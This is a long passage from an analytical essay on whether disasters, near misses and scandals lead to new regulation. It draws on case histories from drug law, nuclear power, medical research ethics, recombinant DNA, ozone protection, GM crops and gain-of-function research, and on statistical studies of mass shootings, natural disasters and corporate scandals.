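Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an official at the Department of Agriculture, organised a group to draft a replacement. David Cavers, a law professor in the group, recalls in his history of the bill, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers, 1939), that Senator Royal Copeland introduced the draft in June 1933 without having read all of it.

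The bill then spent five years in Congress. Opponents included makers of patent medicines, apple growers who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, and publishers who feared losing advertisements. The Senate passed versions in 1935 and 1937 and the House passed its own in 1936, but the two chambers could not agree on which agency should police advertising. The New York Times seems to have put the bill on its front page only once during those years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

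In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors had used safely as a tablet and a powder. The company's chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The law did not require toxicity tests. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives the death toll as 71 adults and 34 children.

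Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. They found one bottle, partly full, on a victim's grave. The FDA could seize the product only because the label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). If the company had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal.

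Cavers thought it quite possible that the deaths would have occurred even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills. Those bills would have made it easier to seize dangerous drugs, but would not have required anyone to examine them before they went on sale. After the deaths, Copeland proposed requiring the government to review the safety of new drugs in advance. The Senate approved this without debate in May 1938, and the Act that President Roosevelt signed on 25 June included a similar provision.

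The deaths strengthened the part of the bill that concerned untested drugs, but they helped the rest less. In March 1938, about five months after the deaths came to light, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission. The bill's supporters, who had lost the same argument in 1936, considered the commission far too lenient.

It is harder to say whether the Act would have passed without the deaths. Ballentine, who wrote for the FDA's magazine, says they hastened it. Cavers thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that *some* law would pass, and that the struggle was over how strong it would be. Cavers admitted to being biased, but the two earlier Senate votes support this view. The case also differs from the tragedy narrative because the public played a small part. Newspapers and radio stations had warned people about the elixir, but Cavers suspected that few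 Americans knew about the new law even after it passed.

A foreign disaster led to the next major change. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused thousands of severe birth defects in the late 1950s and early 1960s, mostly in Europe. The FDA had never approved it for sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had used powers the agency gained in 1938 to delay the application by asking for more evidence of safety.

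Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly because of their high prices, and had introduced a bill that would have weakened their patents. The bill was making little progress until the press reported Kelsey's story in July 1962 and a policy window opened. Congress passed the bill that October, but without its main measures on prices.

The 1962 amendments required companies to show that a new drug worked and to wait for FDA approval before selling it. *Dying for Regulatory Reform*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that favours less regulation, explains that under the 1938 Act a company could sell a new drug unless the agency refused permission. The approval requirement addressed the danger that thalidomide had revealed, since a less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline for refusing permission pass. The requirement to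 show that a drug worked had little to do with that danger, because thalidomide was an effective sedative.

### Nuclear power

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 followed a near miss that few people knew about. In 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio went through a similar series of faults, but an operator closed a valve in time to stop the loss of coolant. J. Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* reports that neither the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acted effectively on the lesson. An engineer also warned in 1977 that the instruments could mislead operators about how much water covered the core, as happened at Three Mile Island. The accident, more than a year later, forced people to study the near miss.

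President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human error. It blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and complacent managers, and was just as critical of the NRC. Carter's advisers backed 38 of its 44 recommendations. They rejected the most controversial one, to replace the NRC with an agency under a single administrator, partly because no key member of Congress supported it. A proposal to halt new construction permits narrowly failed within the commission.

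The NRC stopped issuing licences while it worked on reforms. It installed a direct telephone line from every plant to its headquarters, raised the requirements for senior operators, and ordered plants to improve their instruments. It put inspectors at every operating plant, expanding a programme it had started in 1977. In August 1980 it ruled that no new plant could receive an operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan. These rules were binding and directly addressed failures that the accident had exposed.

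Reactor building in the United States was already in decline before the accident, which people often credit with ending it. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) reports that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 happened before the accident. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), by the same two researchers, notes that the last order came in 1978 and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

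Koomey and Hultman think the causes were mostly economic. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed to around 3% after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Utilities normally aimed for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand required. By 1975 they had 35% more, so they had little reason to build. Interest rates then rose to around 20%, which was ruinous for plants that cost so much and took so long to finish.

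The accident could still have had an effect. The other 60% of cancellations came after it, and the new safety rules raised the cost of plants already under construction. *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* makes the much stronger claim that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. The accident may have prevented a recovery, but it cannot have caused the collapse in orders, which happened earlier.

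The Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 did far more harm. AI Impacts reports that about 30 people died within three months and cites a disputed World Health Organization estimate of 9,000 later cancer deaths. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. That September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two treaties. One requires governments to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how they can request and give help.

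The agency's drafters could build on voluntary guidelines it had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The treaties dealt with secrecy and emergency aid, and left reactor design to each country. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. Some countries reacted more strongly at home. A 1987 referendum in Italy led to the closure of all the country's nuclear plants.

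The accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011 led to different policies in different countries. An earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors, causing hydrogen explosions and a release of radiation. One estimate is that the radiation will eventually cause 130 cancer deaths, probably too few to detect. In Japan, the agency that inspected reactors had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 the government created a separate regulator, which wrote stricter standards and allowed some reactors to restart from 2015.

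Germany passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors in late 2010, then reversed this decision a few months later, after Fukushima. German reactors faced no comparable danger from tsunamis, but Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and a phase-out plan that it had only just weakened. Japan had few fuels of its own to replace nuclear power. Because Japan returned to nuclear power even though the accident happened there, these conditions probably explain more of the difference between the two countries' responses than the accident does.

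### Research on human subjects

In medical research, the decisive incidents were disclosures of harm that had been going on for years. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of hundreds of black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors did not tell the men what disease they had, and withheld treatment even after penicillin became available, because they wanted to learn from autopsies what untreated syphilis did to the body. Estimates of the number who died of the disease range from 28 to more than 100.

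The study's researchers openly published their results in medical journals for decades. Peter Buxtun, an employee of the Service, objected to the study in the 1960s, but a panel that reviewed it in 1969 let it continue. It ended only after the Associated Press reported on it in July 1972. Officials learned little from the article that they could not have known already, but they now had to defend the study to a public that knew about it. This makes the article closer to a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense than any of the explosions or poisonings.

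The year before, the public had also learned that researchers at Willowbrook, a New York state institution for children with intellectual disabilities, had deliberately infected children with hepatitis to study how it spread. An earlier scandal had broken in 1964, when it emerged that doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. After that scandal, more research hospitals set up committees to review experiments. From 1966 the Public Health Service required such reviews for the research it funded, but its own study at Tuskegee continued for another six years.

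In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which set up a national commission whose Belmont Report of 1978 laid out ethical principles for research on people. The Act also led to institutional review boards, which must approve such research in advance at institutions that receive federal funding. The idea of review by committee was about two decades old when it became law. The scandals helped turn an agency's policy into a legal duty, though the duty did not cover privately funded research at institutions without federal money.

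### When an industry regulates itself

Companies sometimes respond to a disaster before the government does. Within two weeks of Three Mile Island, the heads of American nuclear utilities had formed a committee to coordinate their response. They feared that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the industry. They also wanted to limit how far the NRC would intrude on their management.

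The committee created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million. INPO set standards, inspected and rated plants, and pressured executives whose plants did badly. Walker quotes a scholar who called this "management by embarrassment". In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania regularly slept on duty, and it shut the plant down for two years. INPO went beyond embarrassment in this case and persuaded the owner's board of directors to replace the company's top executives.

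American nuclear plants produced power 50–60% of the time in the 1970s and about 70% a decade later. Other measures, such as the number of emergency shutdowns, also improved after the mid-1980s. It is difficult to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC's new rules came into force over the same years and the whole industry supported INPO, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison. Peach Bottom also suggests that INPO's influence depended partly on a regulator that could close a plant.

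The chemical industry's programme is easier to judge. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988 as a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. At first, however, the association had no outside checks on compliance and no penalties for members that broke the codes.

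In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with those of other American chemical companies. Members improved no faster than the rest, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can enjoy the reputation of membership while leaving the costs to others. They could make the comparison only because a 1986 law, which Congress passed partly in response to Bhopal, required factories to report their toxic releases.

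The study measured routine pollution rather than the risk of another Bhopal, so Responsible Care could have reduced the chance of a catastrophe without affecting these results. The programme may also have led every company to improve, including those that never joined. But neither possibility gives a government much reason to accept a voluntary programme in place of rules.

### The four questions applied

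The table applies the four questions for judging causal claims to the main cases. It also shows the time from the incident, or from the first major US press reports of it, to the new rule.

| Incident and response | Time between them | Already under way? | Same risk? | Binding? | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moselle*; 1838 steamboat law | Under 3 months | Yes, the Senate had passed a bill | Yes | Yes, but with no clear standard | Congress strengthened it in 1852 |
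| Explosions of 1851–52; 1852 law | Under 9 months | Yes, many people wanted to replace the 1838 law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elixir sulfanilamide; 1938 Act | About 8 months | Yes, except for the review of new drugs | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Thalidomide; 1962 amendments | About 3 months | Yes, as a bill on prices | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Three Mile Island; NRC emergency planning rule | 17 months | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
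| Chernobyl; two treaties | 5 months | Yes, as voluntary guidelines | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima; German phase-out | Under 6 months | Yes, in a law weakened in 2010 | Loosely | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima; Japanese shutdown | 14 months until the last reactor stopped | No | Yes | Mostly not | No |
| Willowbrook and Tuskegee; 1974 Act | About 2 to 3 years | Yes, as agency policy | Yes | Yes, with federal funding | Yes |

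In most of these cases, a bill, guideline or earlier law already existed, and the disaster helped turn it into a binding or stronger rule. This fits Birkland's view that focusing events speed up existing trends rather than create policies. The review of new drugs in the 1938 Act is a partial exception. Cavers thought a broad licensing system would have been politically impossible, yet after the elixir deaths the Senate approved a limited form of advance review without debate. Disasters can therefore make stronger measures acceptable as well as speed up existing ones.

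Regulatory responses usually match the incident most closely in their details. Inspectors began testing boilers under pressure, the FDA began reviewing new drugs before they went on sale, and nuclear plants had to train their operators better. Disasters had much less influence on matters they did not illustrate, such as who should police drug advertising. A law written after a disaster may therefore protect best against a repeat of that disaster.

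In three of the four histories, weaker rules came first. The steamboat law of 1838 came before the one of 1852, the drug law of 1906 came before the one of 1938, and research hospitals had review committees before Congress required them. These early measures did not prevent the later harm, but working with them taught people what was missing. Cavers says that the FDA, which had spent years enforcing the 1906 Act, supplied most of the ideas for its replacement.

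The short times in the table make governments look more responsive than they were. The steamboat law of 1852 came less than nine months after the last explosions before it, but it took 22 years to get an effective law after the explosion of the *Helen McGregor*, which led Congress to pay for research into the causes. After the Public Health Service began requiring ethical review of the research it funded, it likewise took six years to stop the Tuskegee study. Historians tend to pair a law with the last disaster before it and leave out the earlier disasters that led to nothing.

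## Technologies that do not fit the pattern

Disasters and scandals came before the strongest rules on steamboats, medicines, nuclear power and medical research, but some other technologies do not fit this pattern. Biologists restricted their own genetic experiments although nobody had been harmed. Governments began protecting the ozone layer before they knew there was a hole in it. Europeans turned against genetically modified crops soon after a scare about beef. Although COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, the US government took more than six years to ban funding for the kind of virus research that some people blame for it.

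### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a younger virologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

Two years later, at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some of the biologists present were worried, and the meeting voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, asking it to study the hazards. A much narrower majority voted to make the letter public, and *Science* printed it that September.

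The academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Boyer and James Watson, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. Researchers seem to have complied, although nobody could have forced them to. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

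The guidelines were binding only as a condition of funding. Congress debated several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none, so companies that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines. NIH relaxed them as biologists became less worried, but it did not try to replace them until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy that covers all biological hazards.

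The biologists acted without an accident to prompt them. They were alarmed by a technique that worked as its inventors intended. They could act early partly because few people were involved. The worried scientists were also the ones doing the experiments, a delay did them little harm, and a single agency funded much of the work. They also had selfish reasons to act. Lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be liable for injuries, and many feared that politicians would write stricter rules if scientists wrote none.

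The episode resembles a respectability cascade only loosely. Pollack was junior to Berg, and the signatories in 1974 were more eminent than those in 1973. But Alexander's cascade starts with people who have little standing to lose, and the early speakers here were already respected scientists. The episode fits better with Grace's view that concern grows as people compare notes.

Nobody knows whether the precautions prevented any harm. Most of the experiments turned out to be safer than biologists had feared, and Watson later dismissed the moratorium as an overreaction. The same doubt arises whenever early precautions succeed, because the disaster that would have justified them never happens.

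### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. They had a theory and laboratory data, but nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols anyway, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols. Manufacturers could easily replace CFCs in spray cans because they had cheap alternatives, but other uses, such as refrigeration and foam, continued to grow.

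In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research and to protect the ozone layer. They had failed to agree on limits for CFCs, so they decided to keep negotiating and aimed to sign a protocol in 1987. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole, a fall of more than a third in springtime ozone above one of their stations. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

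Governments began to act before the discovery of the ozone hole was public, but people often retell this history as though the hole came first. AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention among the results of the discovery, although governments had already signed it when the discovery became public. The Option Space says the chemical industry successfully resisted regulation for ten years until the hole appeared, which leaves out the aerosol ban.

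There is good evidence that the hole had little direct influence on the Montreal negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates never discussed Antarctica and worked only from models of the global ozone layer. Those models had not predicted the hole, and some scientists thought that winds or the solar cycle had caused it. The best evidence against CFCs came from research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987, and NASA announced the results two weeks after the signing.

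Even if delegates ignored the ozone hole in their meetings, they could still have been under pressure from voters who had read about it. The Option Space argues that the hole created public and political urgency, but that this helped only because other conditions were in place. The United Nations Environment Programme had been hosting talks for years, the chemical company DuPont was willing to support regulation because it had alternatives to CFCs, and the treaty was designed to start with modest cuts and strengthen them later. DuPont's alternatives were less ready than this suggests, since the company said in 1986 that it would need about five years to bring them to market.

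The ozone hole probably did more to strengthen the 1987 agreement than to create it. In March 1988, after scientists had linked the hole to CFCs, DuPont announced that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments replaced the agreement's 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Countries have now eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

Ozone does not fit the respectability cascade well either. Industry attacked Rowland and Molina for years. Molina had only recently finished his doctorate, but he worked in the laboratory of Rowland, an established chemist. They published in a leading journal, and the US government acted on their theory within four years.

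### Mad cow disease and modified crops

In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, British ministers announced that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. That autumn the first American shipments of genetically modified soya reached European ports, and a few months later newspapers reported the cloning of Dolly the sheep. According to AI Impacts, opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999.

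The usual explanation is that the disease discredited the officials who decided whether food was safe. If so, people had reason to doubt the same officials when they said modified soya was harmless, and were not simply confusing two technologies.

But the two events may be less connected than their timing suggests. In April 1997, more than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering, although Austria had at that point found no cases of mad cow disease in its own herds. In Britain, which had by far the most cases, Tony Blair's government supported the crops. Many Europeans therefore had other reasons to object. Environmental groups were well organised, and the first modified crops offered shoppers no obvious benefit, since they were designed to be easier for farmers to grow. The disease probably strengthened and spread existing opposition, especially in Britain.

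Opposition spread roughly in the order Alexander would predict. Campaigners objected first, supermarkets then removed the products, and in June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new approvals. But a supermarket may drop a product because its customers dislike it, without any change in what its managers feel free to say. The episode also looks like an availability cascade, because alarm grew although nobody had shown that the approved crops harmed people's health. The resulting moratorium ended in 2004, when the European Union resumed approvals, although AI Impacts describes it as still in force. EU farmers still grow very few modified crops.

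### Magic Nano

In late March 2006 German shops began selling Magic Nano, an aerosol for sealing glass and bathroom tiles. Within days about 100 people reported coughing or trouble breathing, and six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. The manufacturer recalled the spray. ETC Group, a campaign organisation, repeated its call for a moratorium on nanotechnology. That May, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that the spray contained no nanoparticles. The "nano" in its name referred to the very thin film it left on surfaces.

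The injuries were real and sealing sprays deserved the attention of safety officials, but the alarm about nanotechnology was false, and no moratorium followed. Mad cow disease had even less connection with modified crops than Magic Nano seemed to have with nanoparticles, yet it harmed the crops' prospects more than the spray harmed nanotechnology's. One likely reason is that investigators could settle the question about the spray with about two months of testing, while no similar test could show whether people could trust food regulators. Campaigners against modified food also had more supporters, and they opposed a product that everyone could refuse to buy.

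### Research on dangerous viruses

In 2011 two research teams altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could travel through the air between ferrets, which catch respiratory diseases much as people do. In nature, H5N1 occasionally infects people but rarely passes from one person to another. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), critics worried about an accidental release and about the publication of results that others could misuse. The experiments became the best-known examples of "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Supporters hope such research will reveal which mutations to watch for in nature.

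The first response came without an accident, as it had with recombinant DNA. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a halt to work on the virus in January 2012. They expected the halt to last 60 days, but it lasted a year. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page *Dual Use Research of Concern and Bird Flu* credits it with prompting a federal policy on risky research that March.

Three mistakes at government laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014:

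- A CDC scientist used a process that may not have killed anthrax bacteria, and officials thought that about 75 workers might have been exposed (PBS's *Following anthrax, bird flu incidents, CDC reviews lab safety protocol*).
- Another CDC laboratory accidentally sent out a sample that contained H5N1.
- Six vials abandoned in a storage room on the NIH campus turned out to hold live smallpox virus, as CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* reports.

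Scientific American's *Poor Oversight Catches Up with High-Security Infectious Agent and Disease Labs* reports that nobody fell ill, so these were near misses. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gives the laboratory mistakes as the reason. But none of the mistakes involved gain-of-function experiments, and the Congressional Research Service lists the continuing argument over the 2011 studies as another cause of the pause.

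The mistakes showed that even leading laboratories can lose control of dangerous material, but somebody still had to connect them with gain-of-function research. In July 2014 a group of scientists including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch cited all three in a statement calling for limits on experiments that could create pandemic viruses. Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses can reassure people, but these three came close together, and critics were ready to explain why they mattered.

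NIH wrote to 14 institutions about 18 projects, and officials later exempted seven of the projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a process for reviewing such research before funding it. No other department set up a similar process. The incidents led to a three-year pause and then to rules under which the work could continue.

### COVID-19 and the ban on funding

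COVID-19 has killed more than seven million people by official counts. Soares and Elmore both treat the pandemic as a warning that governments largely wasted. At the end of 2023, AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on gain-of-function research, but policy has changed since. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a stricter system of review, to take effect a year later. The day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. NIH suspended funding for some projects in June 2025, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The replacement did not appear until July 2026.

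The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition covers seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist a vaccine, if the result could seriously harm public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Scientists whose work might have such an outcome can still receive funding if an independent board first concludes that the work falls outside the definition. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

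The ban covers only part of American research. Laboratories that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would set up a permanent oversight board. It passed a Senate committee by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025). The previous version also passed in committee, but the full Senate never voted on it. AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025*, a legislative tracker, listed no further progress as of May 2026. For federally funded projects, the details depend on each agency's rules, which were due in mid-November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects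 on hold until the agency's rules are in place.

It is unclear whether the ban addresses the cause of the pandemic. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 18 publications and consulted eight experts. None of the publications identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from gain-of-function research. One expert thought COVID-19 had done so "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the other seven identified no definite case. The experts split evenly on whether the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments. If it has, and if the virus came from nature, the ban could leave the country less prepared for the next pandemic. A microbiologists' professional society raised a similar objection in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

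The pandemic probably affected policy mainly through what people in office believed about its origin. Bhattacharya, who has led NIH since April 2025, is a prominent supporter of the theory that the virus escaped from a Wuhan laboratory. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* quotes him as wanting to ensure that "a Wuhan situation never happens again". America's National Intelligence Council considers a natural origin more likely, though with low confidence. Two administrations responded to the same pandemic differently, one with review and the other with prohibition. This fits Kingdon's account, in which a problem can wait years for the politics to change.

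The laboratory theory also provides the best example of a respectability cascade among these cases. Twenty-seven scientists condemned it as a conspiracy theory in *The Lancet* in February 2020. Trump and some Republican senators promoted it, which probably made many scientists even less willing to discuss it. Most of those who kept investigating were amateurs online or researchers without senior posts. In May 2021, eighteen scientists, several of them eminent, wrote in *Science* that both a natural and a laboratory origin deserved serious investigation. Less than two weeks later, President Biden asked the intelligence agencies to look harder at both.

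No decisive evidence had appeared in the meantime. A World Health Organization report that March may have influenced the timing, as it called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely and left many scientists dissatisfied. They could also have reached the same conclusion separately, like Weber's people opening their umbrellas when it rains. Either way, the theory had become respectable about five years before the funding ban.

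A footnote in the 2026 policy also prohibits funding for the creation of "mirror organisms", which would consist of mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one, so the government acted on a theoretical argument, within two years of the warning. As with recombinant DNA, the warning came from respected scientists, some of whom had hoped to do the work themselves.

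### Famous cases are a biased sample

These cases show that a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for new rules. They cannot show how often governments act without one, because they are not a random sample. AI Impacts, for example, describes its catalogue as a list of events that activists use and that lead to policies with effects lasting decades. Such a list is unlikely to include an accident that everyone ignored, although this one does include COVID-19. The Option Space did better by choosing cases that led to different amounts of cooperation, but its other criteria also favoured famous cases.

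This kind of selection can distort the results badly. Suppose ten out of 100 accidents lead to a law. Historians write about nine of those ten, because the law gives them a reason to, but only nine of the other 90. Someone who studies the accidents historians wrote about will find that half led to a law, when only one in ten of all the accidents did.

The catalogue leaves out the flu epidemic of 1977, which may have begun with an accident. Flu viruses normally change every year, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory freezer or a vaccine trial. It spread around the world, mostly among young people, and led to no well-known rules on research.

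People also remember dramatic events better than quiet prevention. In 1990 Britain made it illegal to grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days, a limit that a government committee had proposed in 1984 without any disaster to cite. GAO made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research over about a decade, and agencies had carried out all but nine by December 2025. Few people would call either a turning point in the history of technology, so collections of famous cases probably understate how often governments act without a disaster.

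A fairer test would list all accidents above a certain size before looking at what followed each one. It would still leave out the Asilomar meeting, which no accident preceded. To find cases like that, a researcher would have to start with a list of technologies.

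## Comparisons across many events

Some researchers avoid the bias towards famous cases by counting every event of a given kind, including those that led to no policy change. They have done this for mass shootings, natural disasters, corporate scandals and nuclear accidents. On the whole, they find smaller and less predictable effects than the case histories suggest.

### What would have happened anyway

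Laws also pass in places where nothing has gone wrong, so counting the failures is not enough to measure an event's effect. A researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the event, usually by looking at similar places where it did not happen.

Suppose legislators in one American state introduced 36 gun bills in the year before a mass shooting and 46 in the year after. Meanwhile, the number of bills in similar states without a shooting rose from 36 to 40. The best guess is that the first state would also have had 40 bills without the shooting, so the shooting added six, or 15%. Economists call this method "difference in differences". It assumes that, without the shooting, the state would have changed as much as the others, which might be false if, for example, a different party had just won control of its legislature.

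The bills in this example are invented, but the 15% comes from *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), in which Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra compared American states in this way, using data from 1989 to 2014. They found that a mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in that state over the following year by about 15%. Public mass shootings caused 940 of the nearly 857,000 gun deaths in those years, or about 0.1%, so legislators responded to them far more than their share of deaths would suggest.

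Bills are easy to introduce, and many never pass. When the study looked at laws that did pass, it found that Republican-controlled legislatures loosened gun laws after a shooting, but it found no clear effect in legislatures that Democrats controlled. Someone who counted only bills could easily have concluded that shootings lead to stricter rules.

The main weakness of the comparison is that people in the other states also hear about the shooting. In the example above, the other states might have stayed at 36 bills if the shooting had not been in the news. The true effect would then be ten bills instead of six. The results may also be out of date. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of gun control to be better informed and readier with specific policies than in the past. If Birkland is right that organised groups determine what an event leads to, a similar shooting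 could now have a different effect.

Sometimes chance provides a better comparison. Poliquin and colleagues cite research by Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, who found that disaster relief depends on news coverage as well as need. Eisensee and Strömberg compared disasters that coincided with other big stories, such as the Olympic Games, with disasters that happened when there was less other news. The timing of earthquakes is unrelated to the Olympics, so the disasters that received less coverage should have been just as serious on average.

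### When nearly everyone has had an incident

Finding a comparison is harder when almost every country has had an incident. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) studied 85 countries that each had at least one natural disaster between 2007 and 2011. Under a voluntary framework coordinated by the United Nations, governments graded their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study tested whether countries' average grades rose more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 if their disasters had been unusually frequent or severe by their own historical standards.

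They found no such relationship, whether they measured severity by deaths, people affected or economic losses. If anything, the countries with worse disasters improved slightly less. Yet 63 of the 85 countries reported some improvement in their policies, so a researcher who looked only at what happened after each disaster might have credited the disasters.

The grades are a crude measure, because officials assessed their own governments. Japan reported no overall change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima accident, even though it created a separate nuclear regulator in 2012. A reform like that can easily fail to show up in an average of 22 broad activities. Chile, which also suffered economic losses several times its usual level, reported the second-largest improvement of any country.

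The study also left out countries that had no disasters, so it compares countries that had more with countries that had fewer. If one disaster is enough to prompt reform and further disasters add little, this method would not detect the effect. The disaster database includes events that killed as few as ten people, so a single catastrophe may have mattered even though the general level of damage did not.

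In *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (2018), Hail, Tahoun and Wang searched newspapers, histories and legal records from 26 countries, going back to 1800 where they could, and identified 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations on accounting and investor protection. They then tested, across countries and years, whether scandals in the previous three years helped to predict a new regulation, after controlling for how much the country had already been regulating.

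Scandals helped to predict regulation, but only slightly. A country that had at least one scandal in each of the previous three years was about 6 percentage points more likely to introduce a new regulation than a country that had none. Across the sample, countries introduced at least one regulation in about 21% of years. The result was similar when the researchers allowed an extra year or two for a law to pass.

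Regulations also predicted scandals, even more strongly than scandals predicted regulations. New rules in each of the previous three years raised the chance of a scandal by about 12 points. Hail and colleagues suggest that companies may move their misconduct into areas the new rules do not cover, that the rules may have unintended effects, or that officials may need a written rule before they can identify something as wrongdoing. In the last case, the number of scandals could rise because regulation was working.

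This kind of test cannot show what caused what. A falling barometer helps predict rain but does not cause it, and a growing stock market could lead to more fraud and more rules. The link from scandals to regulation remained when the researchers allowed for national income and inflation. It became only marginally significant when they also allowed for financial crises and for worldwide changes from year to year. When they looked only at accounting scandals and accounting rules, the link mostly disappeared.

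Some of the bias towards famous cases may also remain. An event counted as a scandal only if newspapers covered it prominently and other writers later discussed it. Later writers are more likely to discuss a fraud that led to a law than one that did not.

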